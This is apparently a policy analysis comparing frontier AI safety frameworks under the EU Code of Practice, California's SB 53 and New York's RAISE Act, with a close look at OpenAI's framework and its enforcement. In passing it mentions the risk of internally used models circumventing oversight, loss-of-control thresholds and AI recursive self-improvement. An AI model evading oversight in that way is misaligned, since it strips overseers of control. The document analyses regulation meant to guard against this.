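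A list of partners doesn't show that Anthropic has met the Code's rule. That depends on whether qualified outsiders tested each new model for each systemic risk before release, with enough time and access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the rule with the testing of particular models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of the companies' general policies. This is sensible because a company with a vague framework may arrange excellent tests for one model and skip them for the next.

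Governments have also had more influence over releases than the frameworks suggest. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Under the Code, signatories should describe any process by which governments influence such decisions. In its compliance framework, published a few weeks before these interventions, OpenAI mentions government feedback only as something it may use when assessing risks.

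METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the clearest case of an outside check with consequences for a company's reputation. Anthropic had argued in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. It gave METR additional unpublished material, and METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, though the risk could still have been very low.

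Anthropic's policy probably didn't require this review, because the company had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below even its earlier, lower threshold for automated research. Anthropic still let a critic see unpublished evidence and publicly reject part of its reasoning. But Opus 4.6 was already public, so the review could influence only Anthropic's later decisions, whereas the Code's rule is meant to involve outsiders while the company can still delay the release.

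## Whether one framework can satisfy the EU, California and New York

A developer that answers to three regulators would save a lot of work if one document satisfied all of them. The argument that it can runs as follows:

1. The EU, California and New York ask for largely the same document.
2. Where they differ, the company can write the strictest demand into its text and apply it everywhere.
3. One global text is therefore enough.

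The first premise holds fairly well. The second is workable, but if a company puts a promise that only the EU requires into its shared public text, California and New York can enforce it too. OpenAI has come closest to a single text, though it limits some of its promises to the EU.

### Do the three ask for the same document?

One framework can very nearly satisfy both California and New York. Both laws list the same ten topics for a framework, in almost the same words. In *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement of the California, New York and Illinois laws nearly identical. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White call New York's law "another unique state standard", but their main example is its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which affects what a company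 does in an emergency more than what it writes in its framework.

The Code differs more from the state laws.

| Topic | The Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Systemic risks, including harmful manipulation | Catastrophic risks |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, with reasons | How the developer defines and assesses thresholds; tiers optional |
| Safeguards | Those needed at each tier | How the developer applies safeguards after an assessment |
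| Decision to proceed | Criteria for accepting a risk | How the developer reviews risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use |
| Outsiders | Whether and how they influence decisions | How third parties assess risks and safeguards |
| Forecast of the next tier | Required | Not required |
| Published standards | No separate item | How the developer incorporates them |
| Incident response | No separate item, on METR's interpretation | Required |
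| Internal use of models | Part of the general assessment | Separate item |
| Changes to models | Trigger points for lighter tests | How the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures |

CSIS found that the regimes broadly agree on how to govern frontier models but differ on which models, risks and harms to cover. The EU covers more of each than any current state law. For example, CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 was tracking three models above the American computing threshold and around fifteen more above only the lower European threshold.

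A company can still write a single framework despite that disagreement, because the EU's scope covers most of the American one. It can start from the Code and add the few topics that only the states list, such as published standards.

The state laws also leave companies a lot of freedom in what they write. In its October 2026 report on the three states, AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Such a law requires a company to describe its own method, so it can describe the same method to everyone. A single framework would be much harder to write if each state prescribed particular tests.

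### How much detail New York wants

Kodama and Chen conclude that New York requires a more detailed framework than California. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

It is not yet clear how much more detail New York will require. Even in California, where the law has applied since January, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail as a design choice the state still has to make. New York's law has a section on rulemaking, so regulations may eventually specify how much detail is needed there. Gluck (2026) warns in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the remaining differences between the laws may affect companies trying to comply with both.

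The Code requires a high-level description, but also reasons for the tiers and trigger points. A framework that met the strictest requirement on every point would therefore combine New York's level of detail with the Code's extra items, and much of it would be public.

### Publication, changes and enforcement

| | The Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the framework | AI Office, in full | The public, on the company's website | The public, on the company's website |
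| What the company may hold back | The public gets a summary at most | Redactions, for instance of trade secrets | Redactions, for instance of trade secrets |
| Regular review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
| After a material change | New text to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it | New text and reasons published within 30 days | New text and reasons published within 30 days |
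| Who can impose or seek a fine | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

These rules don't contradict each other. A company could write one full text, send it to the AI Office and publish a redacted copy for both states. New York would require it to keep the original for five years and, as far as it safely could, describe what kind of information it had removed and why. Readers would then know roughly where the gaps were, which they can't tell from OpenAI's public summary.

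A company can describe all of its duties in one framework, but it still has to carry out some of them separately. California and New York both require regular summaries of a company's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, normally every three months. A developer in California can set another reasonable schedule by informing the state, whereas in New York the state office has to agree to it. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and to give officers and directors quarterly summaries of what employees disclose, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

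The duties in New York's law are also cumulative, so complying with another law doesn't excuse a developer from them. OpenAI could use its California framework in New York only because the document met New York's requirements.

### Where OpenAI's text divides

OpenAI applies most of its *Frontier Governance Framework* to both the EU and California, including the risk tiers, the decision on whether a risk is acceptable and the security measures. It makes a few commitments for only one of them.

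OpenAI promises to update a Model Report when the risks change, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. If OpenAI trained a released model further and it became much better at cyberattacks, the promise would apply in the EU. OpenAI makes no matching promise for the United States, although California's and New York's laws both require a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified model.

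This division may leave a gap in the American part of the text. Both states expect a framework to explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. OpenAI explains this most clearly in the passage it limits to the EU. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI doesn't expressly limit its six-monthly check of Model Reports to Europe. Still, a reader in California has to guess how OpenAI would classify the retrained model.

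OpenAI likewise promises a remediation plan for breaches of the Code but not for breaches of the California law. It may simply be following the Code, which requires such a plan. But it also has a legal reason not to promise one for California, because a written plan to correct a violation could help a state attorney general prove that the violation happened.

OpenAI also divides responsibility, with the board of its Irish subsidiary overseeing systemic risk only "for EU purposes". OpenAI doesn't explain what would happen if the Irish directors had doubts about a model that the American company wanted to release. Presumably the company could release the model in the United States while delaying it in Europe.

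A shared text is still possible. The state laws would have allowed OpenAI to promise Model Report updates and remediation plans everywhere. Contrary to what the second premise assumes, it chose to apply the stricter rule only in the EU, which required it.

### OpenAI's framework against New York's list

New York's ten topics are so close to California's that OpenAI's framework already has something on each of them. It describes some "in detail" but not others.

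| New York's topic | OpenAI's framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Names several, including ISO 42001 and the US government's NIST framework, but not how OpenAI applies them to model risks |
| Thresholds | Three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control |
| Safeguards | General promise to match safeguards to a model's capability |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Judgement of remaining risk, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
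| Third parties | OpenAI "may" consult them |
| Updates to the framework and changed models | Yearly assessment and a changelog; clearest rule on changed models limited to the EU |
| Security of unreleased weights | Encryption, access controls, monitoring and staff screening |
| Critical safety incidents | Stages of the response, without definitions or deadlines |
| Internal governance | Responsible companies and boards; more detail in the Preparedness Framework |
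| Risk from internal use | Covered "in some cases" |

OpenAI's thresholds and security section would probably pass, but its coverage of internal use looks weakest. New York requires developers to describe in detail how they manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI writes that its processes apply to some internally deployed models "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms", but doesn't specify which ones. That passage also doesn't cover other internal dangers, such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan an attack, though OpenAI's security measures include monitoring staff for suspicious activity.

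California's list includes the same topic without the words "in detail", so a text that is adequate in California could fall short in New York. OpenAI could fix any shortfall in its first annual assessment of the framework, which is due by 1 January 2027, the day New York's RAISE Act comes into force. It has promised to assess the framework at least once every 12 months from the date California's SB 53 took effect, and it lists changes in the law among the things it will consider.

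### The RAISE Act in company documents

Neither OpenAI's May 2026 framework nor version 3.1 of Google's framework mentions New York. In February 2026, Anthropic included New York's RAISE Act among the laws it addresses through its public documents, but this was a statement of intent, made ten months before the law was due to apply.

OpenAI does discuss the RAISE Act elsewhere, in a policy paper called *A blueprint for a federal framework*. The paper cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as proof of a "meaningful consensus" and asks Congress to adopt their common core, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". It also says the three laws fit with international approaches. If OpenAI believes this, it probably expects its California framework to serve in New York with few changes. The framework also leaves room for more laws, since it is meant to meet "various" frontier AI laws,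 "including" the two it names.

The companies' silence about New York means little, because the duty to publish starts only in January. Registration won't reveal much either. By January, a large developer must file a statement with its business names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and pay a share of the new office's costs. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. But the statute doesn't list the framework among the statement's contents, so OpenAI could register on time without changing its framework.

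New York will probably read the text soon, though with a small staff at first. The office that will administer the RAISE Act made its first full-time hire in September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

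### When a published promise becomes a liability

California and New York can both penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, even if no law required the commitment it broke. This is the main legal argument against writing the strictest requirement into a global framework.

For example, the Code requires signatories to have each new model independently tested before release, unless an exception applies. A company might include this commitment in its shared framework without limiting it to the EU, and then release five models without the test. California and New York don't require the test, but each could argue that the company had broken its framework five times. If courts counted each release separately, the company could owe up to $5 million in California and $13 million in New York ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other four).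 It would owe the states nothing if its framework had limited the commitment to the EU.

These sums are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to be covered. A company with $10 billion in revenue would risk up to $300 million in Europe over the same missed tests, whatever its American framework contained. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier bill would have allowed heavier fines, up to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation, or $10 million for a training run costing $100 million.

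Companies are therefore unlikely to worry only about money. A finding that a company had ignored its own safety framework would embarrass it with customers and other regulators. California and New York also forbid large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim of compliance is easier to prove when the framework makes exact promises.

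In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI was treating the model as High risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore called for safeguards against misalignment that the company hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could.

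The dispute depended on how to read one condition in a document OpenAI had written. A lawyer who had dealt with it would have good reason to prefer general wording next time. OpenAI's compliance framework, published about three months later, sets no particular safeguards for any tier, so nobody could make the same complaint about it. The complaint may not have influenced that choice, since OpenAI could also have wanted flexibility for technical reasons.

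However, vague wording is also risky, because New York can also fine a developer for failing to publish a compliant framework, and a compliant framework has to be detailed. A company that removes every exact promise to avoid breaking one could therefore still violate the law. If the Attorney General's new unit strictly enforces the words "in detail", the RAISE Act could make shared frameworks more specific than SB 53 or the Code has so far. If the unit accepts general descriptions, companies will have little reason to add detail.

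A developer can also withdraw a promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons in time. The legal risk comes mainly from breaking a promise before changing it, so firms should be less afraid of ambitious wording than they seem to be.

### Proposals that could pull the rules apart

California's November proposals would make it harder to write a single framework for all three jurisdictions. The Governor of California lists baseline standards, independent testing, and state powers to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors. Companies would need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models.

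These rules govern conduct, and they are harder to combine than rules about disclosure. If California requires a description of incident response and the EU requires a forecast, a company can easily put both in one document. But if California capped the use of AI to build better AI and the EU did not, the company would have to accept the cap everywhere or run its research differently in different places. A global text could still cover both, but it would need more clauses like OpenAI's "for EU purposes".

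The proposals also reverse a trend. In its comparison up to June 2026, CSIS concluded that mandatory shutdown powers had lost support since California's SB 1047 failed, and that state bills were converging on disclosure. It suggested that SB 53 had created a "lock-in effect", with other states adopting the version that had already survived industry opposition. Five months later, California was considering a shutdown power, and Spangler reports that New York's governor had said her state could require an AI "kill switch". Neither idea is law, and the industry has defeated a similar one before.

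### A federal law in place of the states

Congress could simplify the problem by overriding the state laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would block state rules on the development of frontier models for three years. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the block would cover training requirements, evaluation standards and release conditions, but states would keep their consumer protection laws.

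The draft would replace the duties it removed with similar ones. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares the draft's transparency and incident-reporting requirements with those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The draft would also require regular independent evaluations of whether a company's efforts to reduce risk were adequate, which neither state law does. A company would then write its framework for the EU and the US government, and both would want to know whether its safeguards were good enough as well as whether it had described them.

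Supporters say this would spare developers a patchwork of laws. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece by the people behind a federal proposal, warns against making developers deal with "dozens of different legal regimes". That exaggerates the current burden for safety frameworks, because three states have enacted laws requiring them and those laws require nearly the same document. The argument will be stronger if California adopts its November proposals and other states respond with different ones.

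Much depends on whether the federal duties survive a court challenge. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, because nothing in it makes the override of state law depend on the new federal requirements. If a court struck down the bill's transparency sections, the state laws could remain blocked with nothing in their place. OpenAI might then have no legal duty in the United States to follow its public framework, except perhaps under consumer protection law if it misled people about its practices. The EU would still have the full text, which would not be public.

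The states have prepared for federal rules that don't override their own. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that Illinois could accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own framework duties. California and New York could do so only for incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish a framework that met each state's requirements. The law firm thinks these clauses may also make courts less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly overrides the state laws.

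President Trump's administration has been trying to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court, though KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says it is unclear whether the task force will target the three frontier laws. The November elections have made it harder to predict what Congress will do. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, says that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation, but that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Unless Congress and the president compromise soon, companies will have to publish frameworks for New York in January with California's law still in force.
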